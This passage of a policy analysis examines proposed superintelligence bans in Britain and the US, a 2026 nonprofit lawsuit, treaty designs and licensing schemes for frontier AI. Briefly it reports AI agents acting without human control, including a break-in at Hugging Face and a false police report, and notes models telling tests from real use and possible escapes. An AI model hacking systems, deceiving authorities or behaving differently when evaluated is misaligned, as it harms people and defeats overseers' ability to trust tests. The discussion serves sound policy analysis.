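Under the British draft, a prosecutor would probably charge Amara with recklessness rather than with deliberately developing superintelligence, because she designed the work to improve repairs, not hacking. The first question would be whether the improvement in hacking ability was "material", meaning that an expert in evaluating AI would call it a meaningful increase. Doubling the number of successful break-ins very likely qualifies.

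The draft's presumption of substantial risk would then apply. It is unclear whether Amara could rebut it by showing that the model was far from superintelligence. Another presumption in the same section applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but this one lacks that wording, so a court might treat it as final. However, human rights law allows presumptions against a defendant only within reasonable limits, so a judge would probably look for a way to let her challenge it.

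The prosecutor must still show that Amara ignored the risk or took it unreasonably. This would be easier if she had ignored the official precautions, one of which would require developers to identify harmless skills that tend to improve dangerous ones. Repairing software is an obvious example. If she had skipped that step, and the omission was connected to the risk, the court would treat her as reckless unless evidence showed otherwise. If she had followed every precaution and stopped training on Wednesday, she should be acquitted. If she had seen the test result and let training run until Friday, she would probably be convicted, because the court must consider whether she ignored a test result.

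Amara also has a defence as an individual, but she must prove that she did not intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and took every reasonable step to avoid it. The second of these would be almost impossible to prove once she had seen Wednesday's result.

This is a severe standard for a crime that carries a life sentence. Since 2003, English courts have generally treated people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk, but the draft would also cover a researcher who never thought about it. A supporter could answer that gross negligence manslaughter also carries a possible life sentence without requiring awareness, though that crime requires a death and Amara has harmed nobody.

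The draft tries to encourage people like her to come forward. The home secretary would have to create a system for reporting accidents without fear of prosecution, open to those who can show that they took the required measures. But the act would take effect three months after becoming law, while the home secretary would have six months to set up the reporting system. For up to three months, researchers might be unable to report an accident without risking prosecution.

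In the United States the same accident would cause a different problem, because Larkfield would possess a model with a forbidden ability, whatever Amara had intended. Del Schlangen noted in Reason that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so the company and its staff would risk those penalties if they kept the model after seeing the test.

### Nuclear weapons and human cloning

Sanders and Casar describe their 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some federal offences of helping a foreign weapons programme carry 20 years. But since 2004 the Atomic Energy Act has punished building a nuclear weapon with 25 years to life, so the comparison makes the AI bill look harsher than it is.

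In other ways, the nuclear weapons law makes the bill look more ordinary than it is. The nuclear offence applies only to people who act "knowingly", and nobody builds a nuclear bomb by accident, whereas a developer might create superintelligence while trying to build something else. A bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard. And because the American government makes and keeps thousands of nuclear weapons itself, the law is a precedent for a state monopoly, which was one of Dean Ball's fears about a ban on superintelligence. The law does support the sponsors' point that a government may punish people for making something extremely dangerous before they have used it.

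Human cloning is a closer comparison, because scientists can use many of the same techniques for ordinary medical research. Britain lets licensed researchers create cloned embryos but forbids anyone to place one in a woman. In November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the existing law did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. Parliament passed an emergency ban within three weeks, with a maximum sentence of ten years, and higher courts later overturned the ruling. The definition had seemed sensible in 1990 but failed in the High Court 11 years later. AI changes faster than embryology, so a legal definition of superintelligence or AGI could fail sooner.

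The US Congress never banned human cloning, although almost all its members opposed cloning babies. The House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but senators could not agree on whether to also forbid cloning embryos for medical research, and neither bill became law. The sponsors of a superintelligence ban could easily face the same disagreement over whether to ban its precursors too.

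Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a baby, in Britain or anywhere else. This is some evidence that bans deter people, but cloning might have stayed rare without any law, because it is unreliable in animals, few people want it and there is little money in it. In a related case, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. With superintelligence, punishment afterwards might come too late to matter, so a ban would depend on deterring people beforehand, which is harder when the forbidden product could earn its maker billions.

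### Vagueness

The American bill is more vulnerable in court, because American judges can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. If British judges declare that an act of Parliament violates human rights, it stays in force until Parliament changes it.

A vagueness challenge would most likely target the phrase "could lead to" in the American bill's definition of a precursor. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. Judges applying "could lead to" would have to make a similar guess about technology that does not exist. Anthony Amsterdam argued in *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in the Supreme Court* (1960) that judges often use the doctrine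 to protect other freedoms, such as speech. That would be a further concern for a law about research.

The Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy the reply that laws often regulate categories whose limits only experts can interpret. This is true. For example, a federal law bans new drugs that are "substantially similar" to illegal ones, and in 2015 the Supreme Court rejected the claim that it was too vague. But the Court relied partly on the requirement that the dealer know what the drug is, and a law that punishes recklessness offers less protection. The six listed abilities could probably survive a vagueness challenge if the new department published a test for each. The phrase "could lead to" probably could not survive alone, so Congress should make clear that the list is complete.

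### Free speech

American courts have treated computer code as speech since around 2000. Research might have some protection too. John Robertson argued in a 1970s law review article, *The Scientist's Right to Research*, that freedom to publish means little if a government can stop scientists from finding anything out. On this view, a ban on studying automated AI research would be censorship.

The best reply to a First Amendment challenge is that a government may restrict what code does without restricting what it expresses. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at the copying of films. Alan Rozenshtein, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), doubts that a model's internal numbers are speech at all, since people don't write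 or read them to communicate.

I expect a ban on large training runs would survive this challenge, but MIRI's proposed ban on publishing and teaching certain research would not.

In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

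### Compensation

Neither the British draft nor Sanders and Casar's summary includes compensation for what the government destroys. Denying compensation is easiest to defend after a conviction, since courts routinely confiscate criminals' property. It is harder to defend if Larkfield built its chatbot legally and a new law then requires it to remove the abilities that customers pay for. The British draft would also let the home secretary order a company to stop using a system for six months at a time if the system threatened national security, even if it complied with every rule.

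The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and in 2015 the Supreme Court applied this to a farmer's raisins. But in 1928 the Court let Virginia destroy healthy cedar trees, without paying for the trees themselves, because they carried a disease that killed nearby apple orchards. Even Richard Epstein, whose book *Takings* (1985) argues for compensation for most losses caused by regulation, makes an exception when the government is stopping owners from harming others. Whether the government had to pay for an AI model it seized or destroyed would therefore depend on whether judges believed the model was dangerous. Paying might be wiser anyway, because it would give companies less reason to resist. Britain compensated gun owners when it banned most handguns in 1997.

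### Power for ministers and agencies

The British draft would let the home secretary add to its list of forbidden skills, and so extend a crime that carries a life sentence, without a new act. Parliament's approval is a weak check, since the House of Commons has not voted down any regulations since 1979. In the United States, Philip Hamburger objects more broadly in *Is Administrative Law Unlawful?* (2014) that only Congress should make rules that bind the public.

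Drug law in both countries provides a good answer to this objection. British ministers can add a substance to the most serious class of illegal drugs if both Houses agree, and supplying it can bring a life sentence. In 1991 the US Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's power to ban new drugs temporarily, because Congress had set out when the power could be used. If a legislature had to pass a new act for every dangerous AI skill, it would always be late. The American bill should survive the objection if it gives the department similar guidance, though judges have become more suspicious of agencies that claim sweeping powers.

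### The lawsuit of November 2026

Four nonprofits are trying to stop frontier AI development without any new law. On November 12, 2026, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The Alliance had declined to endorse the Sanders bill in September.

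The groups want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from conducting or directing research into such systems on its own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The case is civil, so nobody would go to prison unless they defied a court order.

The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta base their claim on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups list five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence.

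Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors, filed that week, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also cites recent incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, such as the break-in at Hugging Face and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

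These statements would help show that the executives knew about the risk, and a prosecutor could use them in the same way under either bill. They do not show that taking the risk is illegal. The plaintiffs have a stronger claim over the hacking incidents, because California already forbids unauthorised access to computers, though usually only when someone does it knowingly. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023 by ruling that they can count the resources they spend responding to a harmful practice as such a loss.

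The companies will probably argue that California's legislature has already chosen to regulate frontier AI by requiring disclosure rather than banning it, and that a single judge should not overrule that choice. This argument is strong against a general freeze but weaker against a narrow order about agents that break into other people's systems. On November 13, the day after the groups filed the case, Bot Mutiny reported that no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

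## Can one country's ban work without an international agreement?

A country can enforce a ban only within its own jurisdiction. An American court could dissolve OpenAI, for example, but not DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. Opponents of a ban conclude that the country imposing it would lose its lead and still face the danger, because someone abroad would build superintelligence a little later. President Trump also sees AI as a race. Roll Call reported that he told the United Nations on September 22, 2026, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States led China "by a lot".

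### How much time would an American halt buy?

Scher and colleagues want a halt, but they largely accept this objection. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They base this on benchmark scores that the firm Artificial Analysis had published by October 2025.

In October 2026, Epoch AI similarly estimated that downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. The real gap may be wider, because American companies also have stronger models they have not released. Even so, the gap is probably a matter of months, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's "by a lot".

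Suppose American companies would otherwise build superintelligence in January 2030, and Chinese companies keep advancing at the same speed, six months behind. If the American companies halted today, the Chinese companies would reach today's American level in six months but would not build superintelligence until July 2030. The halt might delay superintelligence by more than six months, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have to make advances without them once they caught up. The delay might be shorter if the Chinese government saw a chance to win and spent more.

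A British ban alone would achieve almost nothing. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company could move the work abroad. The case for Sobel's bill therefore depends heavily on whether other countries would follow.

### Does any state gain from a system that nobody controls?

In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by the London defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. He thinks other states would join, arguing that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty.

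That is true if governments are sure that nobody could control it, but they may not be. Suppose a government gives a worldwide halt a score of 0. Building superintelligence first and controlling it scores +10, a rival doing so scores −10, and loss of control scores −100 whoever is responsible. The average results depend on how likely the government thinks it is that the builder would keep control:

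| Chance of keeping control | Everyone halts | We build it first | Our rival builds it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | +4.5 | −14.5 |
| 80% | 0 | −12 | −28 |
| 0% | 0 | −100 | −100 |

The scores are invented, but they show where Browne's argument works. At a 0% chance of control, a government gains nothing by racing. At 80%, both governments would prefer a worldwide halt, but each would still rather build first than let its rival do so. Neither will stop alone, so a treaty that lets each verify the other's compliance is valuable. At 95%, a government would rather race than sign, and with these scores that preference begins at about 91%. Persuading leaders that control is unlikely may therefore matter more than the details of a treaty.

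### Would a domestic ban lead to a treaty?

A country that gives up something valuable shows others that it is serious. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nine years later, governments agreed to limit CFCs worldwide in the Montreal Protocol. This is a limited precedent for superintelligence, because manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs and no country expected a military advantage from them.

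Nuclear testing is a less encouraging precedent. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped its tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. An American halt on AI could also end with the United States resuming development, but a rival might be ahead by then.

### Can the United States use its chips as leverage?

Supporters of a ban can also argue that China needs American technology. Sanders's March 2026 data center bill would use this leverage by restricting chip exports to countries without similar laws. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the existing limits, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

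The same story gives reasons to doubt how much pressure this creates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy with a license, because it was trying to build its own. Threatening to withhold chips puts little pressure on a country that is ordering few of them. Bessent also thought that Chinese chips were "probably many years behind". If so, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the Americans despite much worse domestic chips, partly by using rented or smuggled American ones.

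Tighter chip limits could still slow China down, especially if superintelligence takes far more computing power than today's models. But they might not persuade China to sign a treaty. If the United States stopped its own companies from building superintelligence and kept the chip limits, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect it of trying to preserve its lead. To get a treaty, the United States would probably have to offer something in return, such as chips for use at inspected sites.

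### A coalition led by two rivals

MIRI's draft agreement assumes that the United States and China don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues make these two countries the only initial members of its Executive Council, which sets policy and controls the budget, and both must agree to every new decision. A technical body handles daily operations, but either country can veto its actions. In an emergency, the body's director-general can change the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

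The United States and China would each also use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both countries, and members may not hide sites from each other's satellites. No one may start a medium-sized training run until American and Chinese inspectors are both present and have approved it in writing. If Britain joined and Larkfield wanted to train a medical model in Leeds with 10^23 operations, Larkfield would need signatures from both an American and a Chinese official.

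The host country must let inspectors into a suspicious site within 24 hours, and each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council must first approve each one by consensus, which is a serious weakness because China could veto an inspection in China and the United States could veto one at home. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. Even under that rule, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

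Taiwan is another difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors.

### Countries that stay out

Members would get help with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out could not own AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then turn to "other means at their disposal". Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against forbidden weapons programmes, so they do not seem to rule out sabotage or force.

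Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped development, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. An international agreement would have to work better than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed that treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence about as dangerous as a massive nuclear war, so the agreement would have to prevent even one country from building it.

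### A gradual start

Neither government is ready for all this, so MIRI proposes starting with transparency and trust-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows. Arms control has often developed this way. But transparency without limits could make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled competing AI teams mathematically and found that the danger increased as the teams learned more about each other's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to skip safety work. The teams in the model could not agree to stop, so the result is a reason to add limits soon after transparency rather than to avoid transparency.

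### The costs, and what critics say

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. The halt might last decades. Before lifting it, they would want to see researchers succeed for years at solving AI control problems, among other conditions.

They also accept that the agreement might collapse quickly. Since it lets countries keep their chips at monitored sites, a government that withdrew might not need long to train a forbidden model. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they already use. Leaders who suspected a secret project might also have to choose between tolerating it and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

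Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang criticised moratoriums in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and that states will break a treaty nobody can verify or enforce. They expect countries to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival project that gets too close to superintelligence.

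MIRI's proposed inspections answer the objection about verification, and its enforcement clauses partly answer the one about force. The objection about armed forces is harder to answer, because a general who doesn't want superintelligence may still want a system just short of it, which MIRI's limits would also forbid.

### One shared laboratory instead

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a different treaty in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Member states would forbid advanced AI development everywhere except in one highly secure international laboratory, and would share the benefits of its work. Companies could still build narrow systems. Andrea Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, which drafted the British bill.

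MAGIC gives countries a better reason to join, since members would get more than protection from a danger. It also partly answers Dean Ball's complaint that a ban would prevent the research needed to end it. But it creates the monopoly Ball feared, and members would have to agree on who controls the laboratory. MIRI would halt advanced AI development until the danger had passed, but its possible conditions for lifting the halt include a globally monitored development project, so the two plans may differ mostly in timing. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would accept MAGIC.

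### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 but did not agree to anything close to a ban. After their September summit in Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Here, "super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel.

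The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations to control or suppress the technology.

The clearest result was on weapons, where Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model, and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

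### What China says it wants

China has publicly been more supportive of international rules than Trump has, but it has not called for a ban either. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that people should keep control of it, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

The foreign ministry was less receptive when American company leaders called for a slowdown that month. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day Guo called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. Guo also said that China gives development and security equal weight and wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, according to Xinhua's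 *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

These statements weaken the claim that China would never accept limits, but they commit China to so little that it could make all of them and still race to build superintelligence. China's preference for the United Nations fits badly with MIRI's two-member council, although Chinese officials might like having a veto on such a council more than they would admit in public. Trump opposes global rules, so he is unlikely to test how much Xi would accept.

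### The treaty clauses and the G20

The American and British bills would both take effect whether or not other countries acted. Both would also require the government to seek an international ban, which is about all a national law can do to bring one about. The American bill assigns this work to its new AI department and the State Department.

Roll Call reported that some people, including in the tech industry, had told Casar they opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. As a compromise, Congress could pass a ban that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one. The United States would then keep its lead until China acted, but China could block the American ban by doing nothing. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has this problem, since it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still have not. Representative Ro Khanna,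 a California Democrat, wants a more modest agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

Sobel's supporters in Parliament want Britain to seek a ban when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and many of the countries most likely to catch up with them. The chair can put superintelligence on the agenda, but the G20 cannot bind its members, and because it works by consensus, Trump could block even a joint statement. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again before Britain's turn as chair, at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

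### Company leaders who would stop if others did

In an interview in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused. Also in Davos, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the race would mainly be between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He said he was confident that he and Hassabis could then work something out.

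In September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Xinhua reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Supporting a slower race is a much weaker commitment than Hassabis's, and Amodei still opposed a general pause in November. Scher and colleagues note that Musk has suggested he joined the race because it would happen with or without him.

Such offers require nothing of a company while its competitors carry on. They could still help a president who wanted a treaty, because Hassabis would find it hard to lobby against an agreement that met the condition he had set.

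## How would a license for advanced AI work?

A government that is unwilling to stop AI development unilaterally could still license it. Companies would keep working, so the country would risk less of its lead. The safety benefit depends on which steps need permission and what an applicant has to prove.

### Company, training run or release

A license can cover a company, a single training run or the release of a finished model.

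| | Company | Training run | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing parallel | A bank's charter | Permission to build a reactor | Approval of a medicine |
| What officials examine | Management, security and safety staff | A plan, since the model does not exist yet | The finished model |
| Main gap | A careful company can still build a dangerous model | Nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities | The company may already be using the model internally |

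A law can combine several kinds of license. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report supporting approval rules for frontier AI, proposes one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. Sanders and Casar's bill would add a charter for the company.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose Larkfield wants to train its next model with 5 × 10^26 operations, under a law that requires a license for both training and release. The obvious trigger is a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, as in California's disclosure law, and Larkfield would exceed it fivefold. But according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including models that advanced the frontier. A license with that trigger would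 not have covered some of the world's most capable models.

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested regulating companies instead of models. The rules could apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research reaches a set amount, for example $1 billion. A company couldn't avoid the rules by training more efficiently, but a small firm that made a breakthrough on a small budget wouldn't be covered.

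Before training, Larkfield can submit only a plan and predictions. Once the model exists, Larkfield can submit a safety case, a structured argument like those nuclear operators write, which cites evidence for each claim about safety. It might argue that the model can't hack well enough to do serious damage or, if it can, that the company's monitoring would catch an attempt in time. Officials would also need to see every test result, because an applicant that runs 50 tests and reports only the best 20 could make an unsafe model look safe.

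Somebody then has to check the claims. Larkfield's staff know the model best, but they want it approved. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that governments license private regulators, which would compete for AI companies' business while meeting government targets. Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, much as banks shopped around for good credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that there are only about five frontier laboratories. A government could test their models itself, perhaps faster than a private testing industry that would have to be built from nothing.

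The standard of proof can be absolute or relative. Suppose a new model breaks into 30 of 100 practice networks, and the best model already on sale breaks into 28. A regulator using an absolute standard would ask whether the new model could do serious harm and would probably refuse the license, while one using a relative standard would ask whether it adds much to the existing danger and would probably approve it. If the relative standard compares each model only with its predecessor, small increases can add up. Allowing each new model to break into two more networks than the last could raise the figure from 28 to 48 after ten approvals.

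An approval can carry conditions. Larkfield might have to start with a small group of vetted customers, keep logs, report incidents within days and apply again after any further training that makes the model much stronger. Without that last condition, a company could get approval for a modest model and then train it into a much stronger one, the way DeepSeek trained V3 into R1.

The regulator also needs a way to revoke the license. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to first give the license holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem. The agency can skip this step if the violation was willful or if public safety requires it. After a serious break-in, Larkfield could lose its license overnight and contest the decision later. Larkfield could cut off customers within hours, but the regulator would still have to decide whether the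 company may keep using the model for its own research.

### The licensing debate of 2023

Licensing got wide attention on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked how to regulate AI, and Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take licenses away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Altman also spoke of a combination of "licensing or registration". Registration is a much lighter burden, since a developer only has to tell the government that a model exists.

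Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists the other witnesses as Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Marcus wanted an FDA-style safety review before a product reached huge numbers of people, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Montgomery preferred to build on existing regulators and focus on risky uses.

That July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, developed the idea further in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that ordinary product rules might fail because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and copies of a model spread easily. They wanted safety standards, requirements to inform the government, and enforcement that might extend to licensing. But they thought licensing the models of 2023 could be too burdensome for the risk involved, and would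 reserve it for models that might cause severe harm, a condition that the models of late 2026 arguably meet.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a one-page framework that would have required licenses for advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and for some high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. An independent body would have granted licenses on the condition that developers managed risks, tested models before deployment and reported incidents. The framework also included audits and strict conflict-of-interest rules for officials, but it set no technical standard for courts or companies to apply.

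Altman later became less enthusiastic about licensing. In May 2025 he told senators that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

### A compulsory test without a pass mark

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal followed with a milder bill, S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would probably not cover most of the Claude models that McCandlish described. Developers of covered models would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories already do secret work on nuclear weapons. On request, they would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

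Nobody could release a covered model without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, and the bill sets no maximum. The department's testers would need to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and would give each developer a report on the risks they found.

But the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests before release. A company that took part and handed over its materials could receive an alarming report and release the model the next day. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* described the process as "testing and approval" and quoted Ball, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The text gives the department no veto, but it also sets no deadline for the tests, so officials might use delays or repeated requests for information as an unofficial veto.

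The release rule applies only when a developer gives outsiders access. A company would have to take part in the programme while training a model, but could use the model internally whatever the tests showed. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology criticised a different federal framework for a similar weakness. Under that framework, the official evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could proceed if the evaluator missed a deadline, so the rule would bind only if the agency had enough staff to keep up.

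S. 2938 leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including possible licensing requirements. The bill's programme would draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. It makes sense to learn what tests can measure before basing licenses on them, but companies could release several generations of models in the meantime.

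### Is a new model like a new medicine?

American drug approval grew out of disasters. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress began requiring companies to show in well-controlled studies that their drugs also work.

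A company that wants to test a new drug on people submits its plan to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI law could apply the first rule to training and the second to release, so that a slow regulator would delay products but not research. People who think a model could be dangerous before its release would want training to require approval too.

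Drug trials are informative largely because of how researchers design them. The pill they test is chemically the same as the one pharmacies sell. Researchers state beforehand which illness they are treating and which result they will measure. They assign the drug at random, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Trials also start small, which limits the harm from a bad drug, and the volunteers resemble later patients closely enough for the results to apply to them.

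Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model has no single illness to treat, and its maker may change it every few weeks. It is also hard to make tests of the model resemble its actual use. If none of *n* patients in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*, or 1 in 1,000 for a trial of 3,000 patients. If Larkfield ran its model through 3,000 tasks without an escape, it could claim the same limit. But if customers gave the model 100 million tasks a day, that limit would still allow 100,000 escapes a day.

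AI tests are cheap, so Larkfield could run 3 billion of them. If none produced an escape, the limit would fall to one escape every ten days, but only if the tests resembled real use. Customers will try things that no tester imagined. A pill also works the same way in a trial as in a pharmacy, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, in which case good behaviour in a test may reveal little.

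Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell found in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that FDA-style approval rules fit frontier AI badly in several ways. Officials would struggle to define the product, and nobody knows the possible harms well enough to assign them probabilities. Many parties build, adapt and run a system, and it can harm people who never used it. Harm to non-users makes trials less useful but is also a reason for stricter control, since people cannot protect themselves from an AI cyberattack by declining to use the product.

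Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of an FDA for AI, which they expected to become more practical with better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation. *Certified Safe* is more favourable to approval rules, but it too recommends that governments do preparatory work before applying them to frontier models.

### Amodei's plan for Congress

Anthropic's Dario Amodei moved close to supporting licensing in 2026. In June he proposed mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30 he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

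Under the outline, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or private testers licensed by them, would examine the model, and evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee would work inside each company. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

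A power to block resembles the FDA's rule for starting drug trials more than its rule for selling drugs. The developer can go ahead unless the government acts, whereas a developer who needs a license must wait for the regulator, even if it is slow. This difference matters most when test results are inconclusive, as they often will be.

Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait six. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26, which makes it a very loose limit. Even a 90-day wait would not restrict how much each model improves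 on the last, and companies would have a reason to argue that their newest model was not "significantly" better.

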